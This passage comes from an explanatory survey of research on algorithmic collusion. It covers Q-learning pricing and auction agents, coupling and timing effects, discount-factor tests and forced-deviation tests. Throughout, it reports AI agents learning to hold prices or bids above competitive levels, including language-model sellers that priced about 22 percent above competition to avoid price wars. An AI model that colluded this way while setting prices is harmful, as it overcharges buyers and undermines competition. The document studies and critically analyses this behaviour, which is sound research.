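Counterfactual updating no longer guarantees competition here because it corrects only part of an undercut's estimated value. The update includes what an undercut would have earned this period, but the full value also depends on the discounted Q-value of the situation that would have followed. Since the agent never undercuts, it never reaches that situation, and the Q-value there stays where training left it. A low Q-value is correct only if the rival really would punish an undercut. The median of 6.25 could therefore reflect real threats of punishment, mistaken estimates left over from training, or both.

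Asker and colleagues doubt that threats explain most of the price rise among own-action agents. When they kept the agents' memory but set the discount factor to zero, so that the agents gave no weight to future punishment, the median price was still 8.75.

### Does counterfactual updating give away the answer?

One can object that counterfactual updating makes agents compete by giving them most of what they were supposed to learn. Q-learning is attractive because it needs no model of the market, but calculating exact counterfactuals requires a complete one. These counterfactuals also assume that the rival would have charged the same price whatever the agent did. This is true within a single round, since both sellers choose at the same moment. But the same assumption defines the Nash price, so it is not surprising that agents who calculate this way end up there.

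Asker and colleagues answer that even a shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price has some idea of what would sell at another. They expect real pricing programs to lie between the two extremes. The version given only the information that demand falls as price rises supports this expectation, because it never observes the rival's price.

The objection matters more for predicting what real sellers will do than for explaining the simulations. Agents with δ = 0 aim only to maximize current profit. At a shared price of 8.34, either agent could nearly double its profit by undercutting the other, so both are failing at their own task, whatever one thinks of the information that would help them. Their owners may not mind, because own-action updating never leaves a seller worse off in this market, whichever rule the rival uses, and both sellers earn far more if both use it.

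### Bidding agents

The same contrast appears in auctions, where buyers gain by keeping bids low. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two memoryless Q-learning agents bid a million times for an item worth 1 to each. The agents could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's bid. In a single auction of either type, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. Over 1,000 runs, the auctioneer's average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

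The winner's incentives explain the gap. In a first-price auction, a bidder that wins by a wide margin can earn more by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. This incentive brings bids down after a disruption, and the two agents can both end up at a low bid again. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by lowering it.

Own-action updating also helps the agents return to a low bid. At a shared bid of 0.20, each agent wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one agent moves to 0.25, it wins every auction until the other follows. They then share the wins at 0.25 and earn 0.375 each. Both still estimate that the old bid earns about 0.40, so they drift back to it. With counterfactual updating, each agent would also calculate that 0.20 earns nothing against a rival that bids 0.25, and its estimate for 0.20 would fall sharply. When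 Banchio and Skrzypacz used counterfactual updating for first-price bidders, bids rose almost to the competitive level. They call the rule shortsighted in a sense, because it leaves out the chance that both bidders will later return to the lower bid.

Bidders need to know the rival's bid to make these calculations. Google began giving bidders this information, in the form of the lowest bid that would have won, when it switched its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format in 2019. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that such disclosure could backfire if bidders store past bids and learn to take turns winning.

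The gap between the two formats may be less general than it appears from these numbers. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) varied many features of the auction and the agents at once. For Q-learning agents with fixed values, the format had a negligible effect on revenue on average, while the number of bidders shifted revenue by about 11 percent. The average could hide a large gap in some settings, but the result is still a reason not to choose an auction format based on one set of parameters.

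### Spontaneous coupling

Two agents without memory can return to a profitable price together although neither knows what the other did. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call this mechanism "spontaneous coupling" in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. The two stuck agents in the two-price game did this after a price war, in which one agent discovered that undercutting was profitable, the other followed, and both then earned only 0.2229. With δ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.15 as before, suppose these low earnings have lowered both agents' estimates for the low price to 0.295, while their estimates for the high price, which neither has tried lately, are still 0.30. Because the high price now has the higher estimate, both agents switch back to it in the same round, earn 0.3375, and stay there until further experiments restart the cycle.

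The outcome depends on both agents switching back to the high price together. If one agent switches back alone, it earns 0.1180, its estimate for the high price drops from 0.30 to 0.273, and it returns to the low price. Its rival earns 0.3679 in that round and has even more reason to keep its price low. After four such failures, the agent's estimate for the high price is 0.213, less than the 0.2229 it earns when both price low, so it returns to the high price only by accident. But the agents often switch together, because they have been earning the same profits and their estimates have moved in parallel.

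Coupling depends on agents learning about their actions at unequal speeds. With two actions and an exploration rate of 10 percent, an agent takes its preferred action 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, so it learns about its preferred action 19 times as fast. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that if an agent learns about all its actions at the same speed, and its rivals keep trying all of theirs, it will learn to take any action that is best whatever the rivals do. Pricing low in the two-price game is such an action. Counterfactual updating equalizes the speeds, and Banchio and Mantegazza used a related result to show that it leads to a price of 2.03 or 2.13 in the 100-price market of Asker and colleagues.

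The exact description of the coupled state assumes that both agents start with the same estimates. If they start with different estimates, the dynamics become chaotic, but in simulations the agents still cooperated about as often as the theory predicts.

Banchio and Mantegazza consider coupling a form of collusion, since its outcomes look like those of a cartel whose members can't observe each other perfectly and sometimes fall into price wars. It is not collusion by Harrington's definition. The low-price phase follows a defection and costs the defector money, but it doesn't deter an agent with δ = 0, which stays at the high price only until it discovers that undercutting pays.

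### Experiments at the same time

Coupling produces cycles, but 64 percent of the runs in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment ended at constant prices. Lambin's *Less than meets the eye* (2024) offers an explanation that also covers those runs. Agents form their first estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, so the estimates reflect a rival that acts at random. When both agents stop experimenting, these estimates are wrong, and own-action updating corrects them slowly and only for the prices the agents still charge.

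A simplified case in the standard market shows how this can raise prices. Two identical agents have no memory and δ = 0, and each has correctly learned the average profit of every price against a rival that picks among the 15 prices at random. Both estimate that the best price is 1.58, with a profit of 0.314. When exploration ends, both charge 1.58 but earn only 0.266, because the rival now charges less than it did on average. Both lower their estimates and move to the next-best price, where they again earn less than they expected. This repeats until they reach the sixth price, 1.70, which is halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. They had estimated its profit at 0.300 and they earn 0.304, so they stay. Either agent could earn 0.321 by going back to 1.58 alone, but since exploration ended each has charged that price only while the other did too, and now believes it earns less than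 0.304.

Real agents' estimates differ by chance, so they wouldn't change exactly together. But Lambin found that a memoryless version of the 2020 experiment also produces prices above the competitive level. He concludes that the high prices there do not result from punishment. In his account, agents experimenting at the same time and learning slowly produce both the high prices and the responses that look like punishment, and neither causes the other.

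This conflicts with the view of Calvano and colleagues, whose memoryless agents priced almost at cost in 2023 once they explored at random. Differences between the markets may be part of the reason. In the 2023 market, a seller that undercuts takes all the customers and nearly doubles its profit, so an agent can detect the gain even with a poor estimate. In the standard market, undercutting from 1.70 raises profit by only about 6 percent, which an agent with a stale estimate can easily miss.

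For agents that can remember, Lambin's result is weaker evidence that punishment does nothing. Those agents might reach high prices by experimenting together and then also learn responses that make undercutting unprofitable. Researchers can find out only by examining how the agents respond to undercutting.

### Repricing at different times

Lambin's mechanism and coupling both rely on agents moving together, as they do in almost all the simulations. Earlier models had agents set prices either at the same moment or strictly in turn. In August 2026, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos let sellers reprice at random moments instead. Whenever one seller reprices, the other also reprices with probability q. Sellers always reprice together when q = 1 and reprice independently when q = 0.

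They first tested memoryless agents with own-action updating and a constant exploration rate, using the standard market's demand formula and 20 possible prices. They measured outcomes with the profit-based collusion index and counted anything below 0.043 as competitive, since some Nash equilibria on this price grid score that high. At a given exploration rate, the index rose with q, and there was hardly any collusion when q was low. The index rose again at very high exploration rates, but only because agents that act at random often charge high prices.

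A second experiment shows why timing matters. Two agents that could set only a high or a low price first made 100,000 updates at the same moments, and they alternated between high-price and low-price phases, as coupling predicts. The researchers then switched them to independent clocks. In the run they present, the agents' estimates fell steadily and both ended up pricing low most of the time. When the agents updated together, only occasionally did one switch price alone, but with independent clocks this is normal. An agent that returns to the high price while its rival's low price is still in force would earn 0.1180, lower its estimate, and go back to the low price at its next opportunity.

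Timing mattered less for some agents with memory, depending on what they could see. These agents had a discount factor of 0.95 and exploration that faded over time. Some saw the rival's current price whenever they repriced, and their index stayed very high even at q = 0. Others saw only the rival's average price since their own last change. They needed frequent joint repricing to keep prices high, and at low q their index was barely above that of agents that play at random. An automatic search for punishment patterns gave the same ranking. Each setting had only ten runs, so small differences between settings mean little.

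Coupling is a poor explanation for high prices that persist under independent timing. Their persistence suggests that the agents that saw current prices had learned something that depends on the rival's behavior, but it doesn't show that they had learned to punish. The collapse in prices among agents that saw averages doesn't prove that their high prices had been spurious, because averaging also obscures brief price cuts, and a seller has to detect a cut to punish it.

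Information about rivals can therefore push prices in either direction. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bidding became more competitive when bidders could see the rival's bid, which they used to correct their estimates. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos studied sellers that used information about rivals to choose their prices, and they recommend that platforms publish averages over time instead of current prices. A platform would need to know how its users' programs use this information before it could predict the effect of disclosing it.

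The timing results also affect how far earlier simulations apply to real markets. Repeated auctions make bidders act at the same moment, and Western Australia has required petrol stations to change prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001. Most shops change prices when stock runs low or customers arrive, so coupling should be much weaker there. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos argue that spurious collusion is unlikely in many markets. But their memoryless agents never stopped exploring, so they kept discovering that undercutting was profitable and had to return to high prices each time. Two agents that stop exploring while both prefer the high price no longer try undercutting, so they can stay at that price whether or not they reprice at the same time.

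## Does dependence on patience reveal a strategy?

A threat of future punishment can deter only an agent that gives weight to the future. Economists therefore test whether high prices depend on threats by training the same kind of agent at different discount factors (δ) and comparing where prices settle. If prices are high even when δ is close to zero, threats cannot be the reason. If prices are competitive at low δ but high at high δ, threats may be the reason.

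The first inference is much safer than the second because it follows from what δ means. The second also requires that nothing else that raises prices depends on δ. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that Calvano and colleagues' case for genuine collusion rests partly on the second inference and partly on how agents respond to forced deviations.

### The 2023 test

Calvano and colleagues varied the discount factor δ in the market where the cheaper seller takes all the customers, using agents with a one-period memory. Undercutting a shared high price nearly doubles a seller's profit for one period. The harshest punishment is for the rival to price near cost forever, which leaves the undercutter with almost nothing. If sharing the market at the high price earns 1 per period, keeping that price is worth 1/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth nearly 2, so keeping it is better only if δ is above about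 a half. Below that, no punishment can keep prices near the monopoly level.

With optimistic initialization, prices stayed high even when δ was close to zero, so those agents had failed to find a profitable undercut. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low δ and rose with δ until the agents earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that these high prices can be genuinely collusive.

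Agents with a low δ priced competitively even though they explored very little, so sparse exploration alone did not raise prices. At the only decay rate Calvano and colleagues give for random exploration, an agent with memory makes less than one random trial per Q-value. Sparse exploration might still raise prices in combination with a high δ. Calvano and colleagues also don't compare the δ at which prices rose with the threshold of about a half, which would have been a stricter test.

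### Exploration raises the thresholds

In the two-price game, the thresholds of about 0.21 for grim trigger and 0.27 for win-stay-lose-shift hold only against a rival that never explores. Den Boer and colleagues calculated how exploration raises them.

Suppose two agents use win-stay-lose-shift and have both just priced high. With exploration rate ε, the rival prices low by chance with probability ε/2. Pricing low gains an agent 0.0304 if the rival prices high and 0.1049 if the rival prices low, so the average gain is 0.0304 + 0.037ε. Without exploration, the punishment costs the agent 0.1146 in the next round. An exploring rival sometimes fails to punish and sometimes prices low by chance, which reduces the expected discounted cost to δ(1 − ε)(0.1146 − 0.182ε). At ε = 0.2, the gain is 0.038 and the cost is 0.063δ, so the punishment deters a price cut only if the discount factor δ is above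 0.61.

Den Boer and colleagues' formulas give these minimum discount factors:

| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | never an equilibrium |

Agents that begin by acting entirely at random therefore cannot settle on a punishing rule until exploration has faded. Den Boer and colleagues proved this for any number of prices and any δ. While ε is high enough, the only equilibrium is to charge the price that is best against a random rival, which is 1.58 in the standard market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that a rival that prices at random doesn't punish anything, so an agent cannot learn from it that undercutting is dangerous.

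The simulations followed this timetable closely. With δ = 0.95 and ε = e^(−0.0001t), grim trigger becomes an equilibrium after 6,633 periods and win-stay-lose-shift after 12,308. Pairs using grim trigger began to appear after period 6,633, and almost no pair used win-stay-lose-shift before period 12,308. By about period 40,000, win-stay-lose-shift had reached its final share of 41 percent.

More than half of the pairs never reached an equilibrium, because they had little time to do so. Two agents that both price low must first try the high price in the same period, usually several times. The chance of this in any one period falls from 2 percent at period 12,308 to less than 0.01 percent at period 40,000. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fade ten times faster, the share of pairs that ended with either punishing rule dropped from 46 to 16 percent. When it faded a hundred times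 faster, the share was 1 percent, and when it faded more slowly, the share rose to about 55 percent. This suggests that the rules are not merely a product of too little exploration, since more exploration should then have made them rarer.

### How patience changes learning

The discount factor is also part of the learning rule, so changing it affects what agents learn even if they cannot make threats. Xu and Zhao show this for memoryless agents by splitting each Q-learning update into two parts. One part moves the action's Q-value toward what the action would be worth if it earned its current profit forever, at rate α(1 − δ). The other moves it toward the agent's highest Q-value, at rate αδ.

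With a learning rate of 0.15 and δ = 0.5, both rates are 0.075. With δ = 0.95, the first is 0.0075 and the second is 0.1425, which is 19 times as large. When a patient agent tries a bad price, the update mostly pulls that price's estimate toward the estimate for its best price, whatever the bad price earned, so experimenting makes the agent overvalue low prices. When the agent takes its best action, the second part of the update is zero, so the agent corrects an overvalued price at a rate of only 0.0075.

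Xu and Zhao model the path to the Nash price as a random walk in which each experiment moves the pair a step closer, a step back, or not at all. A higher δ makes each correction smaller, which lengthens the walk, and makes backward steps more likely. The expected time to reach the Nash price grows roughly in proportion to the length of the walk while forward steps are more common than backward ones, but exponentially once backward steps are more common. The fitted model also predicted convergence times at settings that Xu and Zhao had not used to estimate it.

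If researchers stopped such simulations after a fixed time, they could find competitive prices at low δ and high prices at high δ, the same pattern that threats would produce. *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao's early summary of this work, attributes tacit collusion to a failure to learn the Nash equilibrium, not to strategies that sustain high prices. Its evidence supports this for memoryless agents, which have no such strategies to learn, but doesn't settle what agents with memory do.

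A better version of the 2023 test would also train memoryless agents at every discount factor, to see whether their prices rise too. Calvano and colleagues found nearly competitive prices among memoryless agents that explored at random, which favors their interpretation, but they do not report how those prices vary with the discount factor.

At very high discount factors, the results are the opposite of what we would expect if the agents were using threats. In the two-price game without exploration, both punishing rules deter undercutting better when agents are more patient. Yet den Boer and colleagues found that the share of pairs using either rule fell to zero as δ approached 1, even when exploration faded ten times more slowly. They suggest that the correct Q-values become so large that the agents run out of time to learn them. Staying at the high price forever is worth 6.75 at δ = 0.95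 and 337.5 at δ = 0.999. An agent that keeps pricing high needs about 90 rounds to halve the error in its estimate at δ = 0.95, but about 4,600 at δ = 0.999.

In the 15-price market, the profit-based collusion index also declined as δ approached 1, but it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9. Den Boer and colleagues attribute the high values to the available prices, most of which lie above the Nash price. When they spread the 15 prices evenly around the Nash price, the index fell much further. A high index at a high δ can therefore partly reflect which prices the researchers allowed.

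With language models, researchers can vary patience without changing a learning rule. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the instructions given to two language-model sellers included their discount factor. In a representative run with δ = 0.95, the sellers settled about 22 percent above the competitive price. With δ = 0, they settled at the competitive price of about 1.47 across 10 runs. These sellers have no Q-values to inflate, and one patient seller wrote that its price would help avoid a price war. But telling a language model to value future profits may be enough to make it set high prices, whether or not its rival would retaliate.

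### The agent's patience and its owner's

The discount factor in these simulations determines how an agent updates its estimates. If it also describes how the agent's owner values future profit, collusion comes far too late to matter. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at δ = 0.95 in the standard market, profits after the first 165 periods make up at most 0.1 percent of the discounted total. Training takes at least 400,000 periods, and in the first 165 the agent chooses at random more than 164 times on average.

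Random pricing earns each seller 0.280 per period, more than the Nash profit of 0.2229, but only because most of the available prices are above the Nash price. With 15 prices spread evenly around the Nash price, it earns 0.172. Extending the horizon beyond 400,000 periods would require a δ of about 0.99998, and punishing rules disappear from the two-price game as δ gets that close to 1. In the published version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

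This is a good reason to doubt that a firm with δ = 0.95 would adopt Q-learning for its collusive profits, but it has little bearing on whether a trained agent's policy deters undercutting. After training, the agent discounts from the present, so a punishment in the next round is well within its horizon.

A fixed discount factor is also awkward when prices change often. If they change every hour, δ = 0.95 means that profit a day from now counts only 29 percent as much as profit now, and hardly any real firm discounts the future that steeply. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* avoids the problem by having agents maximize their average profit per period. Such agents have no discount factor to vary, so researchers would need another way to test whether they make threats.

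### A proof that agents can reach a punishing rule

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learning can take agents from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift. The agents remember only the previous round and learn by self-play, which here means both use the same Q-table. In the simplest version, they never explore.

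The proof depends on the starting estimates. In the two-price game with δ = 0.95, the estimate for pricing high must start between 4.46 and 5.57 if both agents priced low in the previous round, and between 5.57 and 6.75 if both priced high. In every situation, the estimate for pricing low starts above the estimate for pricing high, so both agents begin by pricing low.

As they do so, their estimate for the low price falls toward 4.46, the value of competing forever. Once it drops below the estimate for the high price, both agents switch to the high price. They now alternate, pricing high after a round of low prices and low after a round of high prices. Their estimate for pricing low after a round of high prices then falls toward 5.57, the value of alternating forever. Once it drops below the estimate for staying high, they stay high, which makes their policy win-stay-lose-shift.

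The agents never learn to punish in this process. Because they share a table and do not explore, they always choose the same price. Neither ever undercuts the other, so they never update the entries that determine how they would respond to an undercut. Those entries favor the low price only because the agents started out favoring it everywhere.

The same steps can therefore occur when the agents are too impatient for punishment to work. In one example, the discount factor δ is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.15. The starting estimates are 0.255 for pricing high and 0.260 for pricing low after a round of low prices, and 0.30 and 0.31 after a round of high prices. If the agents also start out favoring the low price after an undercut, they again end up with win-stay-lose-shift, even though an undercut would be profitable at this discount factor.

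Bertrand and colleagues also prove a version with exploration, which assumes that δ is high enough for win-stay-lose-shift to be an equilibrium. If the exploration rate and learning rate are small enough, the agents very probably reach either win-stay-lose-shift or the alternating rule. But the argument relies on the agents exploring so rarely that their estimates for other situations hardly change, so here too their response to an undercut depends mostly on the starting values.

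The theorem shows that Q-learning can reach a policy that punishes, but it doesn't explain why 41 percent of den Boer and colleagues' pairs of agents did. Those agents explored heavily and had separate tables, whereas the theorem assumes self-play, which Bertrand and colleagues call the main limitation of their analysis. The agents also started with an estimate of 4.56 for the high price in every situation, which is too low for the proof to apply.

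### Q-learners and people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning agents with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma at four values of the discount factor δ. For people, δ was the probability that the game would continue for another round. Each player earned 25 if both defected and R if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. The human data came from new laboratory sessions with 240 participants and from earlier experiments.

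The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative. It has separate results for Q-learners whose random exploration tried each Q-value about 20 times, as in the standard market, and those whose exploration tried each about 1,000 times.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R = 40:** Q-learners, 20 trials | 0 | 0.4 | 39 | 55 |
| Q-learners, 1,000 trials | 0 | 0 | 20 | 85 |
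| People | 21 | 60 | 80 | 83 |
| **R = 48:** Q-learners, 20 trials | 3 | 31 | 66 | 60 |
| Q-learners, 1,000 trials | 0 | 27 | 81 | 91 |
| People | 45 | 68 | 89 | 88 |

Cooperation generally rises with the discount factor δ, but punishment is often not the reason. With 20 trials and R = 48, the most common policy at high δ was the alternating rule from Bertrand and colleagues' proof, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. An agent with this rule cooperates only after both players defected in the previous round. The share of agents using it rose from 5 percent at δ = 0.5 to 38, 56 and 64 percent at the higher values. Two such agents cooperate only every other round, which explains why cooperation fell between δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.95.

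This rule does not deter defection. After both players defect, an agent can expect its partner to cooperate in the next round. Defecting in that round earns 50, while cooperating earns 48. Both players defect in the round after that whichever the agent chooses, so it gains 2 by defecting without losing anything later.

Patience makes this gain harder to find. To find it, the agent must value the round after a lone defection almost as highly as the round after mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.5, the correct value of both is about 65, and the agent misses the gain only if it undervalues the round after a lone defection by more than 6 percent. At δ = 0.95, the correct value is about 724, and an error of 0.3 percent is enough to miss the gain.

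Some agents also learned to punish defection where the punishment could not deter it. With R = 32 and δ = 0.95, about 10 percent of the agents with 20 trials used win-stay-lose-shift. A defector against this rule gains 18 at once and loses only 7 in the next round, so the punishment is too small at any discount factor. Kasberger and colleagues nevertheless describe the rule as an equilibrium at these values.

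More exploration brought the results closer to what we would expect from deterrence. With 1,000 trials per Q-value, win-stay-lose-shift became the most common policy where both R and δ were high, and win-shift-lose-shift became less common. With R = 32 and δ = 0.95, where win-stay-lose-shift cannot deter defection, cooperation fell from 38 to 8 percent. Dependence on patience is therefore better evidence of a strategy when agents have explored thoroughly.

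Even then, agents needed far more patience to cooperate than deterrence requires. With R = 48, win-stay-lose-shift deters defection at any δ above about 0.09, because a defector gains 2 and then loses 23. At δ = 0.5, the agents that explored most never cooperated, while people cooperated 45 percent of the time.

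## What happens when one trained agent is forced to deviate?

If a threat keeps prices high, a seller that undercuts its rival should provoke a response. But once two agents have settled at a high price, neither undercuts the other, so researchers override one agent's price and watch what the other does. This is the forced-deviation test, which economists also call impulse-response analysis.

### How the test works

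The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train two agents until their preferred prices stop changing.
2. Freeze both policies, so that neither agent learns or explores any more.
3. Override one agent's price for one period, while the other agent follows its learned policy.
4. Return control to the first agent and record both prices until they settle again.
5. Add up the deviator's discounted profits from the deviation onward, and compare the total with what it would have earned without the deviation.

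Suppose two agents in the standard market each charge 1.78 and earn 0.322. Researchers then force one of them down to 1.62, the most profitable price for a single period. It earns 0.354 in that period because its rival can't react yet. In the experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the rival then charged about 1.54 on average and the deviator about 1.56. At those prices the deviator earns 0.248, which is 0.074 less than it earned before the cut. That loss is more than twice what it gained from the cut. Even if prices recovered immediately afterward, the cut would be profitable only if the discount factor were below about 0.42.

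Researchers must choose the deviation's size, duration and direction. Most use the price cut that earns the most in a single period, since it gives the strongest immediate incentive to deviate. They must also choose which agent to force, because two agents in the same market end up with different policies, and one may respond to a cut that the other would ignore. In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, only 28 percent of pairs settled on a single price that both agents charged in every period. Other pairs repeated a cycle of prices, so the researchers forced a deviation at each point of the cycle and averaged the results.

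### The original results

Calvano and colleagues tested all 1,000 pairs from their main experiment. On average, the rival cut its price sharply right after the deviation, and both agents then raised their prices gradually. Most pairs returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. Forcing the cut for five periods instead of one produced a similar pattern.

The deviation was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, according to the main text of the paper. In their online appendix, Calvano and colleagues give slightly lower figures for the same market, 93.6 percent in one table and 91.6 percent in another. On average, the deviator lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. Because that total includes all future periods, a 3 percent loss at δ = 0.95 equals 60 percent of one period's profit.

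The size of the price cut made little difference to the rival's response. From a shared price of 1.78, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 whether the deviator had cut to 1.43 or only to 1.74. After the smaller cut, the deviator also cut further, to about 1.55, as soon as it regained control. Calvano and colleagues argue that this pattern looks like punishment, because a system that mechanically returns to rest after a disturbance would not first move further away. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because two agents that follow fixed tables can pass through almost any prices on their way back.

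A rival might also cut its price because a lower price has become more profitable, not to punish the deviator. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) measures how much of a response this would explain. In its two-seller markets, the price that maximizes the rival's current profit falls by 0.29 to 0.43 for each unit of the deviator's cut. In the example above, the deviator cut its price by 0.16 and the rival cut its own by 0.24, or 1.5 for each unit of the deviator's cut.

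This comparison overstates the case for punishment, because the rival started far above its most profitable single-period price. Against a deviator charging 1.62, that price is about 1.54, which is what the rival charged. The stronger evidence is that the rival moved to 1.54 after every cut, whereas a seller that cared only about current profit would charge about 1.45 against a price of 1.43 and about 1.59 against a price of 1.74. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also finds that Q-learning agents trained to ignore the future do not respond to a cut, while forward-looking ones do.

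Calvano and colleagues also found that, across different learning and exploration rates, pairs earned more where the rival cut its price by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.76. They take this as a sign of genuine collusion. But the rival's price usually fell to between 1.51 and 1.60, wherever it had started. Pairs with higher prices earn more, and their prices also have further to fall to reach that range, so some correlation would appear even if harsher punishment did nothing to support higher prices.

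### When the response is weak

The online appendix repeats the test in other markets. The collusion index in this table is based on profits, and the deviation is always the most profitable single-period cut.

| Market | Collusion index | Rival's price cut | Deviations that did not pay | Periods until prices return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.85 | 12.7% | 93.6% | 5.7 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 | 7.8% | 88.2% | 11.7 |
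| Four sellers | 0.56 | 8.0% | 89.9% | 18.4 |
| Two sellers, large random changes in demand | 0.70 | 12.7% | 84.2% | 5.7 |
| Two sellers, with a third that comes and goes | 0.58 | 0.6% | 43.2% | 9.6 |

In the last market, the other sellers hardly reacted to deviations, and most deviations were profitable. Yet profits were still more than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level, and punishment cannot explain most of that increase. The test can therefore come back negative even when prices are high, so a high collusion index cannot replace it.

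The three-seller market also provides evidence against the idea that too little exploration causes the high prices. With three sellers, each agent has about 50,000 Q-values instead of 3,375, so under the same exploration schedule it updates each one much less often. Calvano and colleagues therefore made exploration fade about 17 times more slowly and lowered the learning rate. The rivals' average price cut grew from 7.8 to 14.6 percent, and prices returned in 7.5 periods instead of 11.7. The collusion index rose from 0.64 to 0.75. If the agents had merely been failing to discover profitable cuts, more exploration should have lowered their prices.

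### Sellers that take turns

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) studied agents that take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two periods. When an agent moves, it sees only the rival's current price. The goods are identical and cost nothing to produce, and the agents choose among seven prices from 0 to 1. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each seller earns 0.125 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1/3 takes the whole market and earns 0.222 until its rival moves.

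Out of 1,000 pairs, 667 reached an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, 241 of them at the monopoly price. Klein forced one agent in each of those 241 pairs to deviate. Prices spiraled downward for a few periods and then returned to the monopoly level, and the deviator lost more than it had gained.

The loss was certain, because Klein had already calculated that both agents in each of these pairs were playing a best response, so neither could have raised its profits by deviating. The test adds that the policies make a price cut unprofitable through a temporary price war. It doesn't show what would have happened in the other 759 pairs. When Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven, almost no pair reached an equilibrium.

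Klein's results also show how averages can be misleading. The average price climbed back gradually after the deviation, but in each run the price jumped straight back to the monopoly level. The average rose gradually only because the jumps came in different periods across runs. In the 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues looked at the spread across pairs as well as the average. Responses varied considerably in the first few periods, but the general pattern of a price cut followed by a return was not an artifact of averaging.

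In a 2026 article, Gonzalo Ballestero extended the study of sequential pricing to randomly fluctuating costs. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* cites the article among the extensions that suggest algorithmic collusion is robust to changes in the market.

### A replication with 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that these agents have learned to punish, but they reproduced the original pattern. They trained 1,024 pairs in the standard market, froze the policies and forced one agent to make the most profitable single-period cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.303 on average from a starting level of 1.775. Prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006 pairs, after 4.7 periods on average.

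The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent, which is close to the figures in the original online appendix. On average, the deviator gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and then lost 0.208 in discounted profit, for a net loss of 0.173. This net loss is a little more than half of what a seller earns in one period when both charge 1.775. In the 78 pairs where the cut was profitable, the rival responded, but too mildly to cancel the gain.

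The training differed from the original in ways that could have affected the results. Each pair trained for a fixed two million periods and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues let each pair play without interruption until its policies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original rules. In all five, the rival responded and the one-period cut was unprofitable. Five pairs are too few to estimate a percentage, but they make it unlikely that the restarts produced the pattern.

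The share of price cuts that are unprofitable can be misleading without the size of the gains, because it counts a tiny gain the same as a large one. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested neural-network agents and found that one-period deviations were unprofitable in only 36 percent of cases. But where punishment did not sustain the high prices, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a percent.

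### Detecting the pattern automatically

Researchers usually judge by eye whether a plot of prices looks like punishment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos wanted to compare many reactions without judging each plot by eye, so they asked whether a computer could distinguish the reactions of trained agents from those of untrained ones.

Each trial forced one agent to cut its price to a random lower level and recorded both agents' next 30 price choices. Fifty trials used trained agents, and another 50 used agents that had made only one learning update, so their behavior depended almost entirely on their random starting Q-values.

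They compared reactions using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to find the best match between two sequences. Suppose one rival charges 1.78, 1.54, 1.65, 1.78 and 1.78 in successive periods, and another charges 1.78, 1.54, 1.54, 1.65 and 1.78. A period-by-period comparison gives a total difference of 0.24. Dynamic time warping gives zero, because the second rival follows the same path but stays at the low price one period longer.

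A clustering program then grouped similar reactions, without being given the number of groups or which agents had been trained. The researchers scored its groups against the true labels, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is no better than chance. When agents always repriced together, the trained agents' reactions formed a dense group. The average distance between two reactions by trained agents was about 13, compared with about 22 between a trained agent's reaction and an untrained agent's. When agents repriced independently and saw only their rival's average price, the program could hardly separate trained agents' reactions from untrained agents'.

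This method avoids the problem with averages in Klein's results, and it can process far more reactions than a person could inspect. But its score measures whether trained agents react alike, not whether they punish. If every trained agent ignored the cut and kept charging the same high price, their reactions would also form a dense group. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos plot examples where prices fall and then recover, but their score doesn't measure whether the cut was profitable. Someone still has to look at the shape of the reactions and calculate the deviator's profit.

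### What a forced cut can settle

In most trained pairs in the standard market, the rival responds when one agent is forced to undercut it. This rules out, for those pairs, the simplest kind of learning failure, in which undercutting provokes no response. The response recurs across hundreds of separately trained pairs and in two independent sets of experiments, and it usually costs an agent that deviates for one period several times what the price cut earned.

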